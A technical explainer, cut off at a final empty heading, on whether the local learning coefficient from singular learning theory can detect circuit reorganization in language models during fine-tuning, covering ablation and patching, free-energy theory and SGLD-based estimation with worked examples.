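# The local learning coefficient as a detector of reorganization during fine-tuning

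## What counts as a reorganization during fine-tuning?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how tightly training data constrain a neural network's weights. Researchers have used changes in the LLC to divide the training of small language models into stages, some of which coincide with the appearance of identifiable mechanisms inside the network. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into a chat assistant or a coding tool, sometimes changes those mechanisms too. Researchers don't yet know whether the LLC can show when such a change happens and in which part of the network. To find out, they need a definition of the change and a way to confirm it without using the LLC.

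### Pretraining, fine-tuning and checkpoints

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are often billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them using a very large body of general text. Each step computes the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning continues training these weights with narrower material, such as worked arithmetic or conversations, or with a reward signal. It therefore begins with a network that already contains working mechanisms.

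A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step of training. Most language models are released with only their final checkpoint, but a few families are released with a series. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studies one such family, the Pythia models. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, with 11 from the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are roughly 2.1 billion tokens apart, and no analysis of them can date an event more precisely than that.

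### Components, circuits and interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of activations for each token position, and these vectors form the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). They read from the stream and add their outputs back to it, so that, leaving aside normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

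$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of its MLP. Because the stream is a sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out in their survey of the field, researchers can split a model's computation into contributions from individual parts. An attention head moves information between positions: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, and adds in a transformed mixture of what those positions hold. An MLP works on each position separately. "Component" here means one attention head or one MLP layer.

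A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example involves the induction head. Given a string "A B ... A", an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position a record of the token just before it, because B alone doesn't indicate that A preceded it. The induction head then matches the second A to the record of A at B's position and copies B forward.

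The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's score. Olsson and colleagues also tested the dependence on an earlier layer. Ordinary one-layer transformers never form induction heads, but one-layer models did learn to benefit from long contexts when the team altered the attention computation so that each position could mix in information from the previous one.

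Seeing a head attend to the right place does not prove that the model's predictions depend on it. Ablation tests this by removing a component's output, or replacing it with zero or an average value, and measuring the damage. Patching replaces the output with the one the component produced on a different input. If $S$ is the set of components under test, $f(x)$ the model's output on input $x$ and $M$ a measure of performance, the effect is

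$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

with $\tilde h$ the replacement activations. Path patching does the same to a single connection, for instance only what the previous-token head passes to the induction head. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit receives corrupted activations. Few circuits meet both standards while staying small; Barez and colleagues put the usual share of behavioural variance explained at 60–80%.

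A drop in accuracy after ablating a circuit is weak evidence that the model relies on that circuit, unless ablating a random set of components of matched capacity does less damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) made this comparison for a colour-copying task in late pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. When the circuit was drawn from the top 30% of components, ablating it reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while ablating the random set reduced it to 38–63%. When the circuit was drawn from the top 10%, ablating the random set did just as much damage. Ablation can also miss a component that the model was using, because networks often contain backup routes, so a component whose removal changes nothing may still have contributed to the task before it was removed.

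### Three ways to change a circuit

Suppose a model has a previous-token head P in an early layer and an induction head Q in a later one, and ablating either head leaves the model unable to copy repeated names.

Fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken the circuit. For example, the developers might train the model on contracts, which repeat the parties' names on every page, and Q might then raise the repeated name's score by twice as much as before. Ablating P or Q would still destroy the copying, and ablating any other head would still have little effect. This change is reweighting, because the same heads play the same roles and only the circuit's strength differs.

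Fine-tuning could also move the function to another head. After a different run, the model copies names as well as before, but head R now attends to the earlier occurrence instead of Q. Before fine-tuning, ablating Q cut copying accuracy from 90% to 10%. Now accuracy stays at 90% when Q is ablated and falls when R is ablated.

Fine-tuning could also build a new circuit. For example, the developers might train the model on ledger lines that each end in a check digit computed from the digits before it. The original model predicts this digit no better than chance. In the tuned model, one attention head gathers the earlier digits and an MLP combines them. Ablating either one reduces accuracy on the check digit to chance.

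A reorganization changes which components carry out a computation, or how they carry it out. Relocation, construction and a change of role within the same attention head all qualify, but reweighting does not. Barez and colleagues cite an example of a role change from pretraining, where induction heads turn into "function vector" heads. The output of a function vector head encodes the task that a few examples in the prompt demonstrate.

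Relocation does happen, at least in pretraining. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160m through 300 billion tokens on several simple tasks. In one task, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. One head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5, promoted the next item in a series (Friday after Thursday) but lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Task performance held steady throughout. The algorithm for the name task also stayed the same, as far as path patching could measure, with the same kinds of head feeding one another in the same order even as the individual heads changed.

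Circuit studies of fine-tuned models have found both reused and new components. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pretrained circuit was still at work after fine-tuning on arithmetic, with more attention heads added to it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that belong to a reasoning model's circuits but not to its base model's.

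The distinction between reweighting and reorganization is less sharp than in the invented examples, because circuit membership depends on a cutoff. Tigges and colleagues took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance, and for the name task they scored it on 70 example sentences. A head near the cutoff could leave the circuit at one checkpoint and return at the next while barely changing what it does. This probably accounts for some of the turnover in published circuits. Convincing evidence of relocation would show one head's ablation effect falling to the level of a random control and another's rising from that level, both over several checkpoints.

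### Why loss and benchmarks can miss the difference

The loss is an average over many tokens, and most mechanisms affect only a few of them. If copied names make up 1% of the tokens in the fine-tuning data and a new circuit lowers their loss by 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the average falls by 0.005 nats, which is too small to see on a noisy loss curve.

Induction heads are an exception, which partly explains why so much of the evidence concerns them. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the loss curve has a small bump there. Over the same period, the advantage of long context (how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th) rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The average loss still hides some of the change, because improvements on some tokens partly cancel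 declines on others. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley".

If relocation moves a function to R exactly as Q loses it, the model's outputs do not change. Every quantity computed from those outputs then stays flat, however precisely we measure it, including the loss, the benchmark score and the loss on copied names alone. A detector has to use either the activations inside the network or, as the LLC does, the loss at weight settings near the current one.

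A benchmark score can also change sharply when the underlying mechanism has not. Barez and colleagues describe the argument that some sudden gains in ability come from the scoring rule, because the share of exactly correct answers can jump while the probability of the correct answer climbs smoothly. Reweighting would then look like the arrival of something new. A score can also collapse while the mechanism behind it survives. If the developers of the invented model train it to decline all requests to repeat a name, its copying score drops to zero even though P and Q still work. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call this kind of added behavior a "wrapper", and *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a similar result in which preference tuning bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it.

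A jump in a score does not reliably show when the underlying change happened. In grokking, a small network fits its training examples early and generalises to new ones only much later. The circuit that generalises grows gradually during the long stretch when test accuracy barely moves, so dating the circuit by the jump in test accuracy would place it far too late.

### What a detector must show

In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus explained to Filan that developmental interpretability applies singular learning theory to training, to find out whether qualitative changes in the loss landscape around a model's weights accompany changes in the algorithm the model implements. Researchers study training as well as the finished model because a single checkpoint can show which components perform a computation, but not when they started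 performing it or what performed it before.

For a measurement of this kind to count as a detector of reorganization during fine-tuning, it should meet five requirements.

1. It responds when a mechanism changes. Testing this takes fine-tuning runs in which ablation and patching have independently established a relocation or a new circuit. Relocation with unchanged outputs is the most valuable test case, since the usual curves cannot register it at all.

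2. It stays quiet when no mechanism changes. Weights keep moving throughout training, and internal representations go on drifting after their meaning has settled, which Barez and colleagues identify as a source of false positives in comparisons between models. One suitable control is a run that simply continues on pretraining data. Another, more demanding, is a run that only reweights a circuit. A signal that looks the same for a strengthened circuit and a relocated one has detected training, not reorganization.

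3. Its timing agrees with interventions. Ablating Q and R at a series of checkpoints shows when the model stops depending on one and starts depending on the other, and the detector's turning point should fall in that interval. Coincidence in time is only modest evidence, though. Olsson and colleagues had just 15 points in training for their large models, and they warned that some third development might have produced both the induction heads and the improvement that accompanied them. It matters, too, whether anyone named the date in advance. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective: researchers found turning points after training and matched them to events they already knew about.

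4. It points to the right component. A single number for the whole network can at best supply a date. A measurement for each head can do more, but its curve need not be abrupt to be correct. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and the sharp transition appeared only in their combined effect.

5. It adds something to the loss curve. An LLC turning point at the step where the loss already shows a bump is evidence that the LLC responds to the event, but anyone with the loss curve had the date for free. The fair comparison also includes other cheap measurements, such as the loss on one kind of token at every checkpoint. The detector has to catch a change that these miss, or identify a component that they cannot.

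## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

Some small changes to a trained network's weights raise its loss sharply, and others barely affect it. The LLC measures how much room there is for changes that barely affect it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it at a local minimum, which is a weight setting $w^*$ with a ball around it in which no other setting has a lower loss. Choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of all settings in the ball whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

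$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity (usually 1), and $c$ is a constant. The loss is the average over the whole data distribution, so the same weights can have different LLCs on different kinds of data.

When $m=1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, which is about a thousand if $\lambda=10$ and about a trillion if $\lambda=40$. Equivalently, as Lau and colleagues explain, specifying the weights to half the tolerance takes $\lambda$ more bits. A low LLC means that the weights have a lot of freedom to vary, and such a minimum is called highly degenerate.

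### Four small examples

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $u^2+v^2$. The settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$, whose area is $\pi\varepsilon$. The LLC is the exponent of $\varepsilon$ in this area, which is 1.

If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The minima form a line, and the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a strip around it whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The strip's area therefore shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2.

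A minimum can also be degenerate when it is a single point. With one weight and loss $u^4$, the allowed settings run from $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the LLC is 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the weight can move 0.1 in either direction, compared with 0.01 for a loss of $u^2$.

The last example is $u^2v^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Products like this are common in neural networks, because if one layer multiplies a signal by zero, the next layer's weight on that signal makes no difference. The minimum is a cross made of the two axes. Within the square from $-1$ to $1$, the area with loss below $\varepsilon$ is

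$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The LLC is 1/2. The multiplicity is 2 because of the logarithm, which comes from the arms of the cross widening towards the centre. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses the same example to show that adding a second weight need not raise the exponent.

These answers follow a rule. If the loss is a product of even powers $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, the LLC is the smallest of the values $1/(2k_j)$, and the multiplicity is the number of weights that share it. A real network's loss rarely has this form, but if it is analytic (equal to its power series near every point), a theorem of Hironaka's guarantees that a change of coordinates can bring it into this form near the minimum. If the change stretches volumes by a factor $u_j^{h_j}$, then $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ replaces $1/(2k_j)$. For $u^2+v^2$,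 polar coordinates turn the loss into $r^2$ and stretch areas by $r$, which gives $(1+1)/2=1$, as before.

### Parameter counts and curvature

In the models of classical statistics, the data determine every parameter. The loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions around the best setting, and the settings within tolerance $\varepsilon$ fill an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so the LLC is $d/2$. A neural network's LLC can't exceed $d/2$ and is often well below it, because many combinations of its weights can change without affecting its predictions.

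The rank of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, counts only the constrained directions in which the loss curves to second order. Half this rank is therefore only a lower bound on the LLC in general. It equals the LLC for $u^2+v^2$ and $(u+v)^2$. But every second derivative of $u^4$ and $u^2v^2$ is zero at the origin, so half the rank is zero, while the LLCs are 1/4 and 1/2. Lau and colleagues point out that earlier work on "flat minima" used the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined if any direction has zero curvature.

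The LLC also doesn't depend on how sharply the loss curves. The losses $u^2$ and $100u^2$ both have an LLC of 1/2 and differ only in the constant $c$. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged, although such changes can alter the curvature almost arbitrarily.

A detector of reorganization should not respond to reweighting. In the following idealised case, reweighting leaves the LLC unchanged but changes the curvature. Suppose that $u$ sets how strongly an attention head reads a signal, $v$ sets how strongly it writes the result, and the loss is $(uv-s)^2$, where $s$ is the strength that suits the data. If fine-tuning moves $s$ from 1 to 2, it only reweights the head. The minima form a curve both before and after, with one constrained direction, so the LLC stays at 1/2. At the point where $u=v$, however, the sum of the curvatures doubles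 from 4 to 8.

The LLC can also miss a reorganization. Suppose two heads in the same layer exchange all their weights. Each head's function has moved to the other, but the network computes exactly what it did before, and every setting near the old weights has a counterpart near the new ones with the same loss. The LLC is therefore the same before and after the exchange. An LLC for the whole network could detect such a move only while it was happening, or if the new head performed the function differently. An LLC for each head would not have this limitation.

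A low LLC also doesn't necessarily mean that the network has found a simple algorithm. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that blends two functions, $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 when the identity is the right answer and only 1/16 when the table is, because of how the weight enters the formula. They suspect that a low LLC is a better sign of simplicity in real networks, but they have no proof.

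### Free energy and the trade between fit and freedom

The volume near a minimum matters in Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings and updates it as data arrive. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$. After $n$ independent samples, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those samples. A region $W$ of weight space collects posterior probability in proportion to the integral of this expression, and its free energy is the negative logarithm of that integral:

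$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed how free energy behaves for large $n$. In the local form that Lau and colleagues use,

$$F_n(W) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region and $O(1)$ stands for terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The first term is the total loss on the data. The second comes from the volume: a setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ contributes almost nothing to the integral, and the volume of settings within $1/n$ of the minimum is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$. The multiplicity makes a small correction in the same way.

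Suppose that solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.40 and an LLC of 40. B saves 0.10 nats on every sample but pays an extra $30\log n$ for its smaller volume. It has the lower free energy once

$$0.10\,n > 30\log n, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{n}{\log n} > 300,$$

which happens at about $n=2{,}300$. Leaving out the smaller terms, the free energies are:

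| Samples | A | B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 676 | A |
| 2,326 | 1,241 | 1,241 | neither |
| 5,000 | 2,585 | 2,341 | B |

Because free energy is a logarithm, a difference of 107 at 1,000 samples means A holds essentially all the probability. The switch to B is abrupt. Only 50 samples past the crossing, the odds are about 80 to 1 for B, if we ignore random variation in the sample. This sudden move of the posterior from one region to another is a Bayesian phase transition. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment, points out that before the crossing, a simpler, less accurate model can beat an accurate, complex one.

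If A and B had the same loss, the posterior would favour the one with the lower LLC at every large $n$. *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC to determine which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states more broadly that the posterior comes to favour the basin with the smaller LLC as data accumulate, but by the free energy formula that holds only when the losses are equal. In the example above the losses differ, and the posterior comes to favour the solution with the higher LLC.

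The formula also requires that the loss be analytic, that $w^*$ be at least as degenerate as any other minimum in its region, and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio stay in proportion to its mean. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this last condition is for real data.

### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Watanabe's result describes a posterior as the number of samples grows. Someone monitoring a fine-tuning run instead sees a single set of weights change during training, often on a fixed dataset. The formula doesn't include training time, so it can't by itself predict that anything will happen at a particular step, such as step 2,300.

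*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares the two kinds of change in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network is trained to reconstruct six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, after compressing them into two hidden units. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and the good solutions are regular polygons. In a "5-gon", five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the sixth input is not represented. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, while the 6-gon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The difference of 1.5 in LLC comes from three weights (the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias) that are free in the 5-gon and fixed in the 6-gon.

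The free energy formula, with a constant term estimated from the prior, predicts the switch from 5-gon to 6-gon at 601 samples. When the team drew weight settings from the actual posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. That is good agreement for a formula that is exact only in the limit of infinite data. The constant term matters at this sample size, because without it the formula would predict the switch at about 445.

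The team then trained the same network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of data. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the same family of polygons, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. Chen and colleagues call these moves between plateaus dynamical transitions. SGD never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although that was the clearest transition in the posterior. The posterior can shift probability between distant regions, but SGD has to travel through the weights in between, where a barrier of high loss can stop it.

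A Bayesian transition need not have a dynamical counterpart. Chen and colleagues conjecture that dynamical transitions in neural network training usually do have Bayesian counterparts. Their analysis supports this for all the transitions they saw except two, where the predicted crossings fell at such small sample sizes that they couldn't tell. Murfet, a co-author, wrote in an online comment that for large $n$ the main requirement for a Bayesian counterpart is that the later solution has the higher LLC. If the loss and the LLC both fall, the new solution is better on both counts, so the preferred solution doesn't change with sample size.

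An LLC curve therefore supports only limited conclusions. A drop in loss together with a rise in the LLC is consistent with a move to a more accurate and more tightly constrained solution, as in the polygons. These changes don't show whether that solution uses different components, since the free energy formula has no term for components.

### Does gradient descent follow the same geometry?

One reason to expect a connection is that noise tends to push a network towards degenerate solutions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, starting from a point of zero loss. For example, the loss $u^4v^2$ has two valleys of zero loss, along the lines $v=0$ and $u=0$. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 in the first valley and 1/4 in the second. If the weights start in the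 valley $v=0$, noise keeps knocking $v$ slightly off zero, where the loss slopes down towards $u=0$. Averaged over the noise, this produces a drift of $-2/u$, which grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero. The weights end up in the valley with the lower LLC and stay there.

Larsson's main theorem extends this picture to any analytic loss and identifies the expected limiting motion on each set of points with the same LLC and multiplicity, but he did not prove that the noisy process converges to that motion. Real SGD noise also varies in strength by direction, and some common networks have losses that are not analytic. The pull is toward lower LLC, unlike the jumps in the polygon experiment, where the LLC rose as the loss fell. So if the LLC falls while the loss stays flat, the model might be drifting slowly along a valley without changing its mechanism.

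There is some experimental support for such a pull. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates, even when the training loss had reached zero. Because optimiser settings can shift the coefficient, comparing two fine-tuning runs with different learning rates would be risky.

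Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to connect SGD to the posterior. They model the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material, where the LLC describes how much space the pores offer. Under this model, the weights SGD settles into follow a tempered version of the posterior, in which probabilities are raised to a power that here depends on how easily SGD can reach each region. They tested this on small networks that classify a toy dataset of two crescents. After the correction, SGD's solutions fell into clusters in nearly the same proportions as posterior samples did. However, they chose the scale of the correction to fit the data, which makes the agreement less impressive.

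The theory fits fine-tuning poorly. It assumes large batches and a distribution that has settled down, and it does not cover Adam, the adaptive optimiser commonly used for language models. It also assumes that the LLC is roughly constant in the region concerned. The paper says this tends to hold away from phase transitions, but a detector of reorganization is mainly meant to catch the moments when it doesn't.

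Levine calls it a central open question whether this geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the link between the theory and stages in SGD training as conjectural. Current work makes a weaker assumption. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a small Bayesian model of its own, so the local posterior can be used to examine the loss around the weights SGD found, even if SGD itself doesn't behave like a posterior. Ablation and patching can then test whether changes in that local geometry coincide with changes in mechanism.

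The definition assumes a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run is seldom one. Suppose that the loss near a checkpoint at $u=0$ is a slope, $L(u)=u$. Every negative value of $u$ has a lower loss than the checkpoint, so half the neighbourhood stays within tolerance however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. The volume therefore never shrinks to zero, and its exponent is zero whatever the network has learned. Pretrained weights at the start of fine-tuning are in a similar position, because small changes to them can usually still lower the loss on the new data. Researchers still compute a coefficient at such checkpoints by sampling weights with a penalty that keeps them close to the checkpoint, but the result is no longer the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

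## How is the coefficient estimated on a trained network?

Researchers estimate the LLC of a trained transformer by drawing random weight settings near the checkpoint and measuring how much higher their loss is than the checkpoint's. Calculating the coefficient exactly would require the change of coordinates from Hironaka's theorem, which is intractable to find for a loss that depends on millions of weights.

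### From volume to average loss

Lau and colleagues derived their estimator from the free energy formula. Subtracting the total loss $nL_n(w^*)$ from a region's free energy and dividing by $\log n$ leaves approximately $\lambda$. The free energy is an integral over the whole region, which is too expensive to compute directly, but Watanabe had shown that the average loss under a modified posterior can stand in for it. In this posterior a factor $\beta$, the inverse temperature, weakens the influence of the data. Lau and colleagues added a quadratic penalty on distance from the checkpoint $w^*$:

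$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term favours weights with a low loss. The second keeps them near the checkpoint, and the localization strength $\gamma$ sets how tightly. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over this posterior. Suppose $n\beta$ is 30, the checkpoint's loss is 2.00 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 2.50. The estimate is then $30 \times 0.50 = 15$.

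The factor $n\beta$ follows from the volume formula. If the multiplicity is 1 and the penalty is negligible, the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the checkpoint's by about $k$ is proportional to $k^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior weights this volume by $e^{-n\beta k}$, which makes the average of $k$ equal to $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying that average by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

The same relation also gives an estimate from the average losses at two temperatures, without the checkpoint's own loss. In the example, doubling $n\beta$ to 60 should halve the excess and bring the average loss down to 2.25. The two averages differ by 0.25, and dividing this by $1/30-1/60$ gives 15 again. This method needs twice the sampling, and noise in both averages affects the result. If a third temperature gives a different answer, the loss near the checkpoint doesn't follow a single exponent at these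 tolerances.

### Drawing the weights

To draw weights from the posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. Starting at the checkpoint, each step applies

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{h}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma(w_t-w^*)\right] + \xi_t,$$

where $h$ is the step size, $L_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ samples and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $h$ in every weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the penalty pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. A step costs about as much as a training step, and the loss that it computes for the gradient also goes into the average.

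*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a full set of hyperparameter values. It used two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights that learned to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The effects of a badly chosen value can be inferred from the update rule and from Lau and colleagues' guidance.

| Setting | Value | Too small | Too large |
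|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $h$ | 0.00005 | The weights don't spread far enough, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge |
| $n\beta$ | 30 | The draws describe the loss far above its minimum | The chain needs smaller steps to remain stable |
| Localization $\gamma$ | 0.01 | The weights can drift to another solution | The penalty outweighs the loss |
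| Batch size | 1,024 | Gradients and average losses become noisy | Extra computing |
| Independent chains | 8 | The estimate has a larger random error | Extra computing |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 | The weights don't spread far enough | Extra computing, and more time to drift |
| Discarded steps (burn-in) | 2,500 | Low losses from the start of the chain lower the average | Few draws remain |

Each estimate uses 12,000 draws, which take 32,000 sampling steps to produce. That is about a fifth of the 150,000 steps that Carroll and colleagues used to train each transformer, with the same batch size. Estimating the coefficient at many checkpoints can therefore take more compute than the training run itself.

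### How short chains affect the estimate

In this configuration, the weights stay near the checkpoint in large part because the chain is short. At each step the penalty moves a weight back by $h\gamma/2$ of its distance from the checkpoint, or one part in four million. A weight with no effect on the loss moves almost freely, and after 4,000 steps it is typically about 0.45 from where it started. If the chain ran long enough for the penalty to balance the noise, the typical distance would be 10. Changing the number of steps can therefore change the region the estimate describes. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) regard what limits the region such chains explore as a central question in explaining why the method works.

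Short chains also underestimate the contribution of weights that the data constrain only weakly. Suppose one weight $u$ adds $0.01u^2$ to the loss. Its exact contribution to the LLC is 1/2, but with the settings in the table the estimate is only about 0.05, because $u$ hasn't had time to spread out. Reaching 95% of the exact value would take around 100,000 steps. If fine-tuning doubles the curvature, the estimate rises to about 0.09.

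A detector could therefore raise a false alarm. In the earlier example with $(uv-s)^2$, reweighting left the exact LLC unchanged, but an estimate from short chains could rise.

A strong penalty similarly lowers the estimate. For a loss of $u^2$, the exact LLC is again 1/2, and a chain that has run long enough gives an estimate of $n\beta/(2n\beta+\gamma)$. With $n\beta=30$, the estimate is 0.49 when $\gamma=1$ but 0.05 when $\gamma=600$.

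### Calibration sweeps and loss traces

Researchers choose the step size $h$ by running the estimator at many values on a few checkpoints and plotting the estimates. Very small steps give low estimates because the chain barely leaves the checkpoint. Very large steps make the estimate rise sharply or the chain diverge. Carroll and colleagues looked for a plateau in between, where the estimate hardly depends on $h$. They repeated the sweep for several values of $n\beta$, kept the largest that still had a plateau, and then chose the largest workable step size so they could run shorter chains.

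A loss trace plots the loss at every step of a chain. It should climb from the checkpoint's loss and then level off, and only the losses after it levels off should count towards the average. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. The weakly constrained weight described above would produce such a slope.

Lau and colleagues also recommend a numerical check on the step size. Classical samplers reject some proposed steps to correct for numerical error. SGLD skips this correction, but one can still compute the probability that a classical sampler would have accepted a step, for example on one step in twenty. The target is an average between 0.90 and 0.95. A lower average means that numerical errors are large and the steps should be smaller, although the paper's instructions reverse this adjustment.

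Such checks don't always agree. Carroll and colleagues tried the Geweke diagnostic, a standard comparison of the start and end of a trace, and most of their chains failed it badly. They judged the test too sensitive to trivial trends and instead measured the percentage difference between the first 10% and the last 50% of each trace. It was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. But a small percentage drift in the loss can be a larger percentage change in the estimate, because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss. A drift of 1% in an average loss of 2.50 is 0.025, which moves the estimate of 15 by 0.75, or 5%.

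### The tolerance set by the temperature

Watanabe's theory recommends $\beta = 1/\log n$, or $n\beta = n/\log n$. Carroll and colleagues trained on 153.6 million sequences, for which this is about 8 million, but they used $n\beta = 30$ for stability. The LLC is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero, and the lower value moves the estimate away from that limit. At $n\beta = 30$, an estimate of 15 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.5 above the checkpoint's.

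A single weight with loss $u^4+0.01u^2$ has an LLC of 1/2 at zero, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. Further out, the loss is approximately $u^4$, which has an LLC of 1/4. If the penalty is negligible and the chain runs long enough, the estimator gives 0.50 when $n\beta$ is 8 million and 0.26 when $n\beta$ is 30.

The temperature also limits which mechanisms have a visible effect on the estimate. In an earlier example, a new copying circuit lowered the average fine-tuning loss by 0.005 nats. If $n\beta$ is 30, completely breaking that circuit multiplies the posterior probability by $e^{-0.15}$, or 0.86, so the sampler will readily move to weights where the circuit is broken. If the circuit's effect on the loss adds to the other effects, it can contribute at most $30\times0.005=0.15$ to the estimate. A change of that size would be hard to see in a total of 15, and harder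 still in the totals that larger models produce. Raising $n\beta$ would help, but only with smaller steps and longer chains.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

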